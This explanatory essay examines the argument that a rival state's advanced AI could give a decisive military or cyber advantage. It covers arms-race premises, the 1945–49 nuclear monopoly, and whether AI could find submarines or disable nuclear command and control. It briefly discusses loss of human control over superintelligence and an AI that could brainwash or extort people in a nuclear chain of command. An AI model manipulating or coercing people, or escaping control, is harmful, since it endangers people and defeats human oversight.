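# Could a Rival's Advanced AI Be a Decisive Military or Cyber Threat? The Claim, the Evidence and the Case Against Restraint

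## The argument in outline and the terms it uses

On 8 September 2026 Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, told an audience in Washington that the United States has to win the race with China to develop artificial intelligence (AI), because "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins. *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) quotes him as saying that if China were to "pull away from us on AI", "nothing else would matter". *Estados Unidos*, a Spanish-language wire story from CNN Chile, adds his view that even a defence budget of $1.5 trillion would then no longer protect the country, and that the US cannot pause because the Chinese will not. Senator Bernie Sanders had just called for an immediate pause, and on the day Bessent spoke Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and warned publicly that the people who build AI believe it could kill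 everyone by the end of the decade.

Bessent's reasoning is common in American politics and in the AI industry. People who use it argue that AI developers must not stop or slow down, because a rival state, nearly always China, would then be the first to have AI powerful enough to dominate other countries by military or cyber means. The argument contains at least five claims, although it can sound like a single claim about who is ahead, and speakers usually state only one or two of them.

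### Kinds of AI, and what a lead is

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Usage varies a good deal. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), a survey of expert views, found that some experts use "superintelligence" for AI that surpasses the brightest human minds in every domain, and others for AI that surpasses the combined intelligence of humanity. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) explains that the Trump administration prefers "superintelligence", or "SI", as its name for AI in general, so an American official who mentions a "superintelligence dialogue" with China may simply mean talks about AI.

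The differences matter because a claim can be true of one kind of system and false of another. Someone may find it obvious that a superintelligence would overturn the military balance and still doubt that the best model on sale this year would.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time, so a model at the frontier in 2023 is now far behind it. A country's lead is the time by which its most capable AI is ahead of another country's, usually given in months. In April 2026, for example, Bessent put the American lead at three to six months, as Curtis reported in *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race*.

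People who agree that a lead in AI matters can disagree widely about how long it must be. The Republican congressman Brian Mast argued in an article posted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) that six days could count, because the leading country would have that time to find and fix holes in software, while a rival with the same lead could exploit them. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a nation three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines.

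### Kinds of restraint

Restraint is any deliberate limit on AI development. Racing is the opposite policy, developing AI as fast as possible to stay ahead of a rival. Restraint covers measures with very different drawbacks, though much of the public debate treats them as one thing.

A pause, which Sanders called for, stops development altogether or above some level of capability. Pacing slows development without stopping it. For instance, developers might spend longer testing each model before they train a stronger one. Ordinary safety rules set conditions that developers must meet, and any delay is a side effect. Amodei's essay gives a fairly full example of such rules, modelled on the US air safety regulator. Any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power would have to undergo outside tests for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated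 research that could speed up the other three. Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their intentions. The government could block a model that presented unacceptable risks.

Some measures are too weak to count as restraint. In May 2026, President Trump signed an order that asked companies to voluntarily share advanced models before release. Less than two weeks earlier, he had put off signing a similar order because he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China, according to the article from the Office of Senator Jim Banks.

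People use the argument against rules as well as pauses, but it is not equally strong against each. A halt of several years could use up a lead of a few months. A test that holds back a finished model for three weeks delays the developer by three weeks at most, and perhaps less if work on the next model continues in the meantime. Any of these measures could apply in one country or in both, and the worry that a rival will overtake is about limits that apply in only one.

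Export controls are a different instrument. They are meant to lengthen the lead by denying advanced chips to a rival, and they leave developers at home free to go as fast as they like.

### The five premises

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. Advanced AI gives the country that leads in it a decisive advantage.
2. If developers here hold back, the rival takes the lead.
3. The rival would use that lead to dominate.
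4. Domination by the rival is worse than the risks of racing.
5. No agreement would bind the rival to hold back too.

Therefore developers here must not hold back.

In nearly every version of the argument, "here" means the United States, but an official in Beijing could assert all five premises with the countries swapped.

In premise 1, a decisive advantage is a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on a rival that cannot effectively resist or retaliate. Bessent's remark about the defence budget comes close to asserting this. Other official claims are weaker. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan, which *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes at length, promises "broad economic and military benefits" to whoever has the largest AI ecosystem. Such benefits might be valuable without being decisive, so a reader can accept the plan's sentence without accepting premise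 1.

Premise 1 also leaves the timing unspecified. Mateusz, in a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, separates the theoretical thesis that AI could in principle give a superpower a decisive advantage from the practical thesis that the US can get such AI in present conditions, and soon enough to justify the investment. The theoretical thesis could be true of AI in 2100 without bearing on whether a company should delay a model next spring.

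Premise 2 is about the effect of holding back alone. It depends on how long the lead and the delay are, and on whether the rival can keep advancing when the leader slows. That is doubtful if the rival makes much of its progress by copying the leader.

Premise 3 concerns intentions. Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, said in March 2026 that if the Chinese win, "they'll seize the moment and dominate us" (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Exclusive*, 2026). Vice President Vance has warned that after a pause Americans could be "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", which suggests dependence more than conquest.

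Premise 4 compares the risks of racing with the risks of moving too slowly, so it needs an estimate of both. The risks of racing include accidents, a war provoked by the race itself, and loss of control. Most people who use the argument do not compare the two explicitly. Pete Hegseth, the member of Trump's cabinet who heads the US military, did so while ordering AI into a range of military systems, saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what humans intend.

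Premise 5 is easy to confuse with premise 2, and Bessent's line that the Chinese will not pause could support either. Premise 2 describes what happens if one country stops alone, while premise 5 rules out both stopping. According to Mateusz, advocates of racing more often claim that China would race whatever the US did than defend the US starting a race. That claim makes diplomacy look pointless before anyone has tried it.

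The conclusion needs every premise. Without premise 1, the rival's lead is an ordinary commercial and military problem. Without premise 3, the lead is real but the rival does nothing terrible with it, and without premise 5, the two countries could hold back together. Someone who rejects a premise may still want fast development for other reasons, such as new medicines or profit, but those are separate arguments. The premises also don't require that American domination would be good, since a person can dread a Chinese victory without hoping for an American one. Mateusz lists the claim that American domination would be good as a further thesis.

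No premise follows from the others, but evidence for one can change how likely another looks. If AI is decisive, a state has more to gain by cheating on an agreement, which makes premise 5 more plausible. Believing that AI is decisive also makes racing more dangerous, because a state that expects to lose everything has a reason to attack before its rival finishes. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman base their report *The Manhattan Trap* on this second effect, arguing that the assumptions that motivate the race also imply its worst risks.

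### Why China, and who builds frontier AI

China is the rival in this argument because of its AI ability and its form of government. In a January 2026 essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei writes that China is "second only to the United States in AI capabilities" and the country most likely to overtake it, and that its government is autocratic and "operates a high-tech surveillance state". Ability bears on premise 2 and form of government on premise 3. The argument requires both, so it would not apply to a friendly democracy with equally good models or to a hostile state with none.

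In both countries, companies rather than government laboratories build the frontier models. The main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with Meta also spending heavily. The best-known Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* adds MiniMax, Zhipu and the electronics maker Xiaomi. In April 2026, according to the Asia Society, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models, were Chinese. But American firms control roughly 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and China around 10 percent, according to Colin Kahl in *Foreign Affairs*.

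### Who accepts which premises

The premises are independent, so people can combine them in many ways, but four combinations account for most of the debate. The table gives the typical form of each, though individual views vary.

| Position | 1. AI is decisive | 2. Holding back loses the lead | 3. The rival would dominate | 4. That is worse than racing | 5. No agreement would bind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
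| Race | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Slow down within the lead | Yes | Not if the delay is modest | Yes | Yes, if the lead is really lost | Open |
| Seek a mutual halt | Usually yes | Yes, if one side stops alone | Open | No | No |
| Doubt that AI is decisive | No | Open | Open | No | No |

Bessent can represent the race position, with a qualification about premise 5. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* reports that in November 2026 Bessent supported talks with China on testing models before release and a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. Bessent has ruled out a pause, but a person can believe that no treaty would stop Chinese development and still think some smaller agreements are worth making.

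Amodei is the prominent figure who comes closest to holding the second position. His June essay describes AI as likely to be "the dominant source of military and economic power for any nation", and calls for democracies to deny chips and chip-making equipment to their adversaries. It also calls for the binding tests and the power to block releases. These proposals are consistent only if a country can accept some delay at home without losing first place, which means that premise 2 is false for modest limits. Still, Amodei asks for rules in that essay, not a slower pace as such, and some readers would move him to the row above. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a response to the January essay, Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that Amodei "essentially affirms his commitment to racing".

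Those who seek a mutual halt often agree with the racers about how powerful AI will become but disagree about who would control it. Amadori and colleagues call the racers' outlook the dominance doctrine, and point out that it assumes the builders of a superintelligence can keep it under control. On the rival view, which they call the extinction doctrine, humans lose control whichever country gets there first. A passage that Mateusz quotes calls such a contest a "suicide race" because it ruins both sides as soon as one finishes, whereas an ordinary arms race leaves its winner ahead. China would then have its own reason to stop, which is why this position rejects premise 5 as well as premise 4. A 2024 statement by scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing takes a moderate form of the position. It proposed internationally coordinated red lines, including one that no AI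 system should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction. These would limit what AI may do without halting all advanced development.

Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson, both law professors, reject premise 1. They argue that competition in AI has no finish line, since advances leak to rivals through publication, copying and espionage, and that even radically advanced AI might not neutralise a nuclear deterrent. They concede that the strategic advantages of a superintelligence are "potentially enormous", but object to building one on the grounds that nobody yet knows how to align it. This puts them closer to the people who want a mutual halt than their title suggests. Amadori and colleagues have a third category, the replacement doctrine, for people who expect AI to take over much human work without upsetting the balance between states.

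## What counts as a decisive advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, "decisive strategic advantage", in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, quote his definition as "a level of technological and other advantages" high enough for its owner to achieve "complete world domination". Premise 1 requires less. A state that could dictate terms to one rival, but not to everyone else, would have a decisive advantage over that rival without meeting Bostrom's definition.

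*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines a decisive advantage as a state's ability to secure the outcomes it prefers by every kind of power, and to keep doing so indefinitely. The paper adds that, against an armed opponent, the harm the state expects from retaliation must fall below the level it would find unacceptable. With nuclear weapons, that level is very low. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) suggests that the US might win an all-out war with China but would not risk even one major American city to do so.

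Whether an advantage is decisive depends on what the other side has. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, a technology good enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and dominating others may be much harder than threatening to destroy them.

### Dominance below and above the nuclear threshold

In their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang separate two levels of dominance. At the lower level, a state can beat its rivals in any contest in which nobody uses nuclear weapons. At the higher level, which they call a "strategic monopoly", it can also cancel its rivals' nuclear deterrents. Amadori and colleagues quote them as saying that such a state "could reshape world affairs on its own terms" and comparing a country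 that alone had superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

Both levels are well above an ordinary military edge. The political scientist James Fearon, in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), gives two recent examples of such an edge. Early and skilful use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and helped Ukraine stall Russian advances. Fearon expects AI to bring more gains of this kind and thinks they could decide who holds disputed land. That matters a good deal to the people who live there, but new weapons have had this effect many times before.

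North Korea shows how much the two levels differ. Its population is 7 percent of America's, its economy is tiny by comparison, and the US has thousands more nuclear warheads. In a non-nuclear war, the US would be overwhelmingly stronger. Yet Fearon finds no sign that this superiority has let Washington coerce the Kim regime into giving up its bomb or changing its foreign policy. Before 1945, a state so outmatched would have been nearly helpless without a powerful ally.

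Because the United States has nuclear weapons, Bessent's remark about the defence budget makes sense only at the higher level, where China's AI would have to neutralise American nuclear forces as well as defeat American armies.

### Aschenbrenner's case for military dominance

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that superintelligence would give whoever holds it a decisive military advantage. He made the argument in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, and both advocates and critics of racing have used it since.

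Aschenbrenner's argument starts with AI that can do AI research. Such systems would build better systems, which would do the research faster, leading to an intelligence explosion and then superintelligence. The leading country could then run billions of copies as scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best human scientist. If it set them to work on weapons, they would make a century of military progress in less than a decade. In his twentieth-century illustration, an army would go from horses and rifles to modern tanks in a couple of years, to supersonic fighters and nuclear missiles in a couple more, and to stealth aircraft and precision weapons a couple of years after that.

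New designs would still need factories. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to solve robotics, so that machines do the physical work too and robot factories multiply. Economic growth could reach tens of percent a year, and the leader could produce millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. Its forces would then be more advanced and more numerous than anyone else's. He thinks they could probably destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival used them.

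Only the start of this chain is observable in late 2026. AI writes most of the code at the leading companies and does a growing share of their research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in its November 2026 "Q3.5 Timelines Update" that AI is already speeding up research at one company. The update's forecasters all think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down a lot.

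The rest of Aschenbrenner's argument is conjecture. An increase in research speed does not show that the speed-up will feed on itself for long enough to reach superintelligence, as an intelligence explosion requires. Nobody has compressed decades of weapons research into a few years, and no country has robot factories that multiply as he describes. He concedes that unknown frictions could slow things down, but argues that "no godlike advances are necessary", because a lead of a few decades in fairly familiar technology has been enough for a decisive advantage before.

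### The Gulf War of 1991

Aschenbrenner's evidence is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, with roughly as many or more troops, tanks and guns than the American-led coalition, and months to dig in. The coalition had guided munitions, early stealth aircraft, and sights that let its tank crews see further in darkness and dust. Aschenbrenner counts 292 coalition dead and 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi dead, with 31 coalition tanks lost and more than 3,000 Iraqi ones. The ground war took 100 hours, though it followed more than five weeks of bombing.

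The 1991 Gulf War is about the best historical example of lower-level dominance, but it is less clear that a lead in AI would produce the same result. Aschenbrenner puts the coalition's technological lead at 20 to 30 years and thinks that being one to three years ahead on superintelligence could have the same effect. By his figures, a century of progress would take about ten years, so a country that alone has superintelligence would gain about ten years of weapons technology per calendar year and would need two or three years to open a gap like the one in 1991. The lead of three to six months that Bessent claimed in April 2026 would produce a gap of two and a half to five years, which an opponent might partly offset with numbers, terrain or better planning.

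Aschenbrenner writes that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion, where a few months separate roughly human-level systems from far superior ones. The leader might then win before building many new weapons, for example by using hacking to shut down the other side's forces.

Iraq was also an easy opponent. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, concludes from the later Iraq War that a military unprepared for modern battle should not fight an elite one. He expects AGI to bring real but smaller gains against an advanced military that lacks it. And Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the coalition could attack without risking its own cities.

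Even so, the victory was limited. The coalition achieved its stated aim of driving Iraq out of Kuwait but left Saddam Hussein in power. The US removed him in 2003 but then could not impose the kind of government it wanted, even though, as Weisiger points out, it did not lack military strength. If imposing one's will includes deciding how another country is governed, a battlefield victory may not be enough.

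### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

For just over four years, from its first atomic test on 16 July 1945 to the Soviet Union's on 29 August 1949, the United States was the only country with a weapon that could destroy a city. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* treats this monopoly as America's opportunity to become what Bostrom calls a "singleton", a single decision-maker at the top of the world that no one can challenge. Americans seriously discussed building up the arsenal and then threatening a nuclear attack.

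While the United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union did not behave like a country that had to take orders. It tightened its hold on Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin from June 1948 to May 1949.

The United States had only nine atomic bombs in mid-1946, thirteen a year later and fifty in mid-1948, according to declassified figures, and aircraft had to carry them past Soviet defences. In *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter, readers disagreed about whether this arsenal could have won a war. One thought that a ruthless American government could have struck Soviet cities, built more bombs before the country recovered, and dominated the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few more cities might have provoked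 it to overrun the rest of Europe.

Nobody can now settle whether the American nuclear monopoly after 1945 was a decisive advantage. Bostrom points out that a government offered even odds of ruling the world or being destroyed would probably decline. If so, the advantage might have been large enough for a reckless leader to act on but too small for a cautious one. That should worry people who fear a Chinese lead, since Truman's caution is poor evidence of how another leader would act. But it also means that a monopoly on a terrible weapon does not automatically give a country control over a rival.

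The advantage was also temporary. According to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), the atomic bomb gave the US unparalleled influence, but then led to an arms race that brought the country closer to destruction than ever before. President Kennedy put the chance of war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even.

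### Could a monopoly on superintelligence extend itself?

People who expect AI to be decisive have a good reply to the nuclear case, which is that a superintelligence could improve itself, invent other weapons and help its owner stop competitors. An atomic bomb cannot design a better bomb, and owning one did nothing to slow Soviet physicists. As Amadori and colleagues describe it, once AI does the research, any gap between the leader and the rest can only grow, so even a small initial lead becomes impossible to close.

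How far that is true depends on the kind of growth. Suppose AI capability doubles every six months in both countries and the rival is six months behind. The absolute gap grows, but the rival always has half the leader's capability. The leader's relative advantage grows only if each advance brings the next one sooner. Suppose instead that the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. By the end of a year, the leader has completed many doublings and the rival, still six months behind, has completed one.

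Growth like that must eventually reach a limit, perhaps of energy or physics. A rival free to continue would reach the same limit six months later. To make its lead permanent, the leader therefore has to stop the rival's programme within those six months. Amadori and colleagues include this step and say the leader could use threats or force. The US declined to do something similar before 1949, though a superintelligence might make it much easier. Sabotaging a few data centres would be a far smaller step for a cautious government than bombing Moscow.

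There are also reasons to doubt that the gap would widen so quickly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite an argument that extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, which makes it harder to advance the frontier than to catch up with it. A follower can also train its model on the leader's outputs, a method called distillation, or steal the leader's model. But they accept that AI might find more efficient ways to train AI, and these gains might not slow down in the same way. They leave the question open, which seems right because the current speed-up in research is compatible with either outcome.

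### Conditions for a decisive AI advantage

For premise 1 to hold, an AI lead would have to be large enough and last long enough, produce systems that work reliably and reach the armed forces in time, and leave the other side without a usable nuclear response.

A decisive lead may have to be large. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that advocates of racing seem to imagine a level of capability that would dominate even the level just below it, but progress may be smoother. If AI systems advance through numbered levels, a country might need to be at level 30 while its rival is at level 15 to have a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman conclude that only an extremely rapid or discontinuous leap in military capability would be decisive, because with gradual gains other states could run their own projects and keep rough parity. In KatjaGrace's discussion, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano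 similarly thought very fast change could be decisive, especially if it surprised most of the world, but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

The lead must also last until the leader has finished using it. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, a guide to judging possible routes to domination, calls the time this takes the "breakout time". If a new weapon takes three years to build in quantity, a six-month lead in AI may give the leader only six months' use of the weapon before the rival has something similar. This condition is much easier to meet if the leader can stop the rival early, and harder if the rival can steal the model.

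Reliability matters because the leader has to know in advance that the attack will work. Fearon's chapter in Kreps and colleagues explains that this is difficult because an operation to disarm a major power would happen once, with thousands of parts that all had to function, and nobody could rehearse it against the real target. AI might improve the simulations, but planners would struggle to tell whether its forecasts were better or just misleading. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the researchers Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argue that even a 95 percent effective first strike would leave the basic risk unchanged. That figure could mean that 30 out of 600 warheads survive, or that the whole plan has a one in twenty chance of failing and exposing the attacker to full retaliation.

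A superintelligence cannot defeat an army until someone deploys what it invents. Even a well-designed drone swarm requires factories, supply chains, training and many decisions by people who disagree, and Fearon doubts that intelligence alone can speed up all of these. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, told a Senate subcommittee that, historically, adopting a new technology well has mattered more than inventing it first. He still took seriously the possibility of a sudden "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack that disables the victim's ability to strike back with its own cyberattacks. Cyberweapons are the obvious candidate for a short breakout time because they require computers but no new factories.

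Against a nuclear power, the leader must also be able to stop retaliation. Fearon says it could either destroy the other side's weapons before they are launched or build a defence that stops practically all of them. He considers both unlikely, while Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would probably achieve the first. Their disagreement matters less for countries without nuclear weapons. A Chinese AI lead that was large, lasting, reliable and quickly deployed might overwhelm Taiwan's own defences. To dictate terms to the United States, China would also need a way to counter American missile submarines.

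## Could AI disarm a nuclear power?

Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first attack. A country that has it can lose most of its arsenal and still destroy the attacker's cities. The United States, Russia and China all try to keep this ability by spreading their warheads among submarines, bombers and land-based missiles, so that no single kind of attack can reach them all. This is the hardest obstacle to a decisive advantage for a rival with better AI, because the rival could win every battle and still face nuclear retaliation.

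In his 2025 chapter "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon follows the strategist Thomas Schelling in arguing that nuclear weapons were revolutionary because a state could use them to destroy an enemy's population without first defeating its army. Fearon compares older wars between great powers to wrestling matches, which were decided by size, strength and skill. He compares conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A country with a booming economy or a better army still has to bid, and a weaker country that cares more about the outcome can outbid it.

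Researchers have proposed four ways an attacker might avoid nuclear retaliation. It might find and sink the submarines, track missiles that move by road, cut leaders off from their weapons, or build a defence that stops nearly everything the other side launches. Sinking America's submarines would still leave its silos and bombers, so an attacker would probably have to combine several of these methods.

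### The arithmetic of a first strike

Suppose a country has ten missile submarines at sea and an attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each one. If the ten attacks succeed or fail independently, the chance of destroying all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent. That leaves about a 40 percent chance that at least one submarine survives, and one carries enough warheads to destroy many cities. Even with a 99 percent chance of destroying each submarine, the attacker would face about a 10 percent chance that at least one survives.

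This result depends heavily on the assumption that the attacks are independent. Suppose instead that the attacker relies on a single detection method with a 95 percent chance of revealing every submarine and a 5 percent chance of revealing none. The chance of success against any one submarine is the same as before, but the ten attacks now succeed or fail together.

| Illustrative assumption | All ten destroyed | At least one survives |
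|---|---|---|
| 95% against each, independently | 60% | 40% |
| 99% against each, independently | 90% | 10% |
| One method, 95% likely to work on all ten | 95% | 5% |

A real breakthrough would fall in between, because the sea varies from place to place. But the comparison shows why a new way to see through water would be more alarming than steady progress at hunting individual submarines.

It also qualifies Fearon's point that nobody can rehearse a disarming strike. A navy could test a detection method for years on its own submarines and by quietly following its rival's. But it could not rehearse sinking all of the rival's submarines at nearly the same moment, before surviving crews received orders to launch.

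### Finding submarines

Navies find submerged submarines mainly by sound, because water carries sound a long way but blocks light and radar. With passive sonar, a navy listens for machinery and propellers. With active sonar, it sends out a pulse and listens for the echo, but the submarine's crew can hear the pulse from much further away than the navy can make use of the echo, and can avoid it. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) describes how quieter machinery has shortened the range of passive sonar. In 2009 a British and a French submarine collided in the Atlantic.

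A moving submarine also leaves a wake, slightly changes the water's temperature and distorts the earth's magnetic field. Sensors can detect the magnetic effect only at close range. Radar can sometimes detect a wake's effects at the surface, but Stefanick found no evidence that radar can reliably track a submarine moving slowly at great depth.

Whatever the sensor, software has to classify each faint signal as a submarine or noise, thousands or millions of times an hour when searching a large area. Making the software more sensitive helps it detect more submarines but also produces more false alarms, which can overwhelm the searchers. AI could improve this trade-off, combine readings from many sensors and direct fleets of underwater drones.

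Stefanick estimated how long a search would take under assumptions that favour the searching side. In this scenario, five Russian or Chinese missile submarines patrol 3 million square kilometres of sea near home. Ten American attack submarines look for them, already knowing which region each one is in. They detect any submarine within 10 kilometres, never have a false alarm and meet no resistance. If the missile submarines stayed still, the search would take 63 days. If the missile submarines moved slowly, the attack submarines would need about 180 days for a 95 percent chance of finding each one, which gives a 77 percent chance of finding all five. After 60 days, the chance of finding all five would be about 10 percent. American missile submarines patrol an area roughly ten times as large, so a search for them would take about ten times as long.

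In this model, search time falls in proportion to the area the hunters cover per hour. To cut the search from 180 days to one, they would need to cover 180 times as much area per hour, by detecting submarines from much further away or by using far more searchers. Cheap drones could provide the extra searchers, but they would also have to report what they find. According to Stefanick, the number of drones required depends mainly on how far they can communicate covertly. A signal that carried even 10 kilometres would probably be too loud to stay secret.

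The most recent assessment of detection technology, Sanchez's *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (2026), is also sceptical. It examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and concluded that only AI applied to passive sonar improves detection, that the improvement is incremental, and that a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. Warmer seas may even make submarines harder to detect. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) found that acoustic detection range is shrinking in most areas.

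Chinese engineers have made a much stronger claim, that AI-driven hunting cut a submarine's chance of survival to 5 percent in their simulation. A team led by Meng Hao of the China Helicopter Research and Development Institute published the study in August 2025, and Chen reported it in the *South China Morning Post*. Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal note in *Chinese Submarine Warfare*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, that the simulated defenders had many layers of linked sensors. China could most easily install these in waters it already controls or in narrow passages.

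China is trying to build something like this under a plan called "Transparent Ocean", which would use AI to combine data from sensors on the seabed, buoys, ships, aircraft and satellites. In *China's Undersea Strategy*, Horowitz (2026) told a congressional commission that the parts he could find evidence of were still in research or at the prototype stage. He considers an AI-enabled transparent ocean unlikely because communication under water is so difficult, but he still expects the plan to threaten American undersea superiority over time, particularly near China. Erickson (2026) similarly judges that China's submarine hunting is improving inside the First Island Chain, which runs from Japan past Taiwan to the Philippines, but is much more limited beyond it. American missile submarines can fire from well beyond the chain.

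Some researchers are less confident that submarines can stay hidden. In *Transparent Oceans?*, Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues warned that the task of avoiding detection may become "insuperable". A 2025 article from City St George's, University of London, suggested that the oceans may become transparent to sensors by the 2030s.

The reassuring forecasts also depend on the pace of research. Stefanick looks about 20 years ahead and Sanchez looks decades ahead, but if AI compressed decades of research into a few years, as Aschenbrenner expects, their dates would be too late. Some of their reasons depend less on that pace. Background noise limits what any algorithm can extract from a recording, and a sensor network across the Pacific would take time to build and be easy to notice.

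The side hiding its submarines can use AI too. Stefanick thinks it would gain more than the side searching for them, because a navy has the most data about waters near home, where it can look for anyone trailing its submarines. It can also use decoys as simple as an underwater loudspeaker that plays a recording of a submarine. Fearon relays a more drastic suggestion from the researcher Andrew Lim. If submarines ever became easy to find in the oceans, the US could put its missile submarines in Lake Superior, Russia in Lake Baikal and China in Lake Qinghai, where no enemy vessel could follow.

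American submarines are quieter than Chinese ones and have far more ocean to hide in. Better detection would therefore threaten China's fleet well before America's, so China has more reason to worry about an American lead in AI than the United States has to worry about a Chinese one.

### Tracking mobile missiles

Russia and China keep some of their long-range missiles on trucks. To destroy one, an attacker has to know where the truck is and where it will be when a warhead arrives, perhaps half an hour after launch. A single satellite in low orbit passes over too quickly to keep watch, and between passes crews can drive off or hide under trees or in tunnels.

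More satellites would narrow these gaps but produce far more images than people could inspect. AI could search them as they arrived, combine them with radar and intercepted signals, and learn a crew's habits well enough to guess its next move. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy, describes such tracking as part of a long contest between hiders and finders, in which AI would help both. In Ukraine, both armies have used many decoys that imitate the look, heat and radar signature of real equipment to make the other side waste ammunition. AI could also put false objects into a satellite's images or feed misleading data to the software that reads them.

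Fearon relies on Edward Geist, who wrote a 2023 book on AI and nuclear warfare. Geist argues that combining sensor data well enough to find every launcher is computationally intractable, so even a superintelligence with a quantum computer could not do it. That seems too strong to be a guarantee. Computers often find good solutions to problems that are intractable in the worst case, and a careless army might make its launchers easier to find. Fearon argues more modestly and more convincingly that the attacker lacks information the defender can hide, and that the defender can add decoys until the problem is too hard.

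Less is publicly known about tracking mobile launchers than about detecting submarines, and the war in Ukraine is an imperfect guide because nobody there has tried to find every launcher in a country at once. Such tracking hardly matters for the United States' land-based missiles, which sit in silos that any rival can already locate. They are protected by their number and by the option of launching them before enemy warheads land.

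Bombers are easier targets while parked. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and attacked bombers on their airfields with them. A nuclear power can respond by hiding its bombers or keeping some in the air. Fearon argues that smuggling could also help the defender, because a country that feared losing its missiles could smuggle nuclear bombs into an enemy's territory.

### Disabling command and control

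Nuclear weapons are useless if nobody can order their launch. Command and control is the system of sensors, communications and people that detects an attack and carries orders to launch crews. An attacker could try to hack it, jam it, destroy its parts or kill the people who give the orders. In the United States, as far as is publicly known, only the president can order a launch. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) calls this a single point of potential failure.

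AI could find software flaws faster, guide small drones to a leader, or imitate the voice and face of someone in the chain of command. The Modern War Institute cites an estimate that the American nuclear command system has more than 250 parts on the ground, in space, in the air and under water. An attacker therefore has many places to break in, but the defender also has many backups.

Fearon points out that an attack on communications has only a temporary effect. Crews and technicians would start working to restore contact, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons before contact was restored. Damage to the weapons from a cyberattack could last longer, though repairs would eventually undo that too. His main countermeasure is the air gap, which keeps a system physically separate from outside networks. Where a radio link is unavoidable, he suggests strong encryption and random codes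 on paper. Goldstein and Salib add that the weapons are not networked and that much of their technology is old and simple.

An air gap can be breached. Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges around 2010, reached machines that were not on the internet. An insider can also carry a program across the gap, and Fearon concedes that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or extort the relevant people. No one can tell from public evidence how secure these systems are because governments keep the details secret.

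Governments may also create new weaknesses by adding AI to nuclear command and control. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, who then led the American nuclear forces, told senators that AI would "enable and accelerate human decision-making" in this area. If an attacker fed the AI false data, a president might receive a wrong assessment even though every communication link still worked.

### Near-perfect missile defence

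If an attacker cannot destroy or disable the weapons before launch, it might try to shoot them down. It can try during the first few minutes while the rocket is burning, during the long coast through space, or just before impact. A burning rocket is bright and has not yet released its warheads, but an interceptor must be very close to reach it in time. The coast through space allows more time, but with no air to slow it, a light decoy balloon travels alongside a heavy warhead and can pass for one. Near the target, the atmosphere strips the balloons away, but very little time remains and each battery can protect only a small area.

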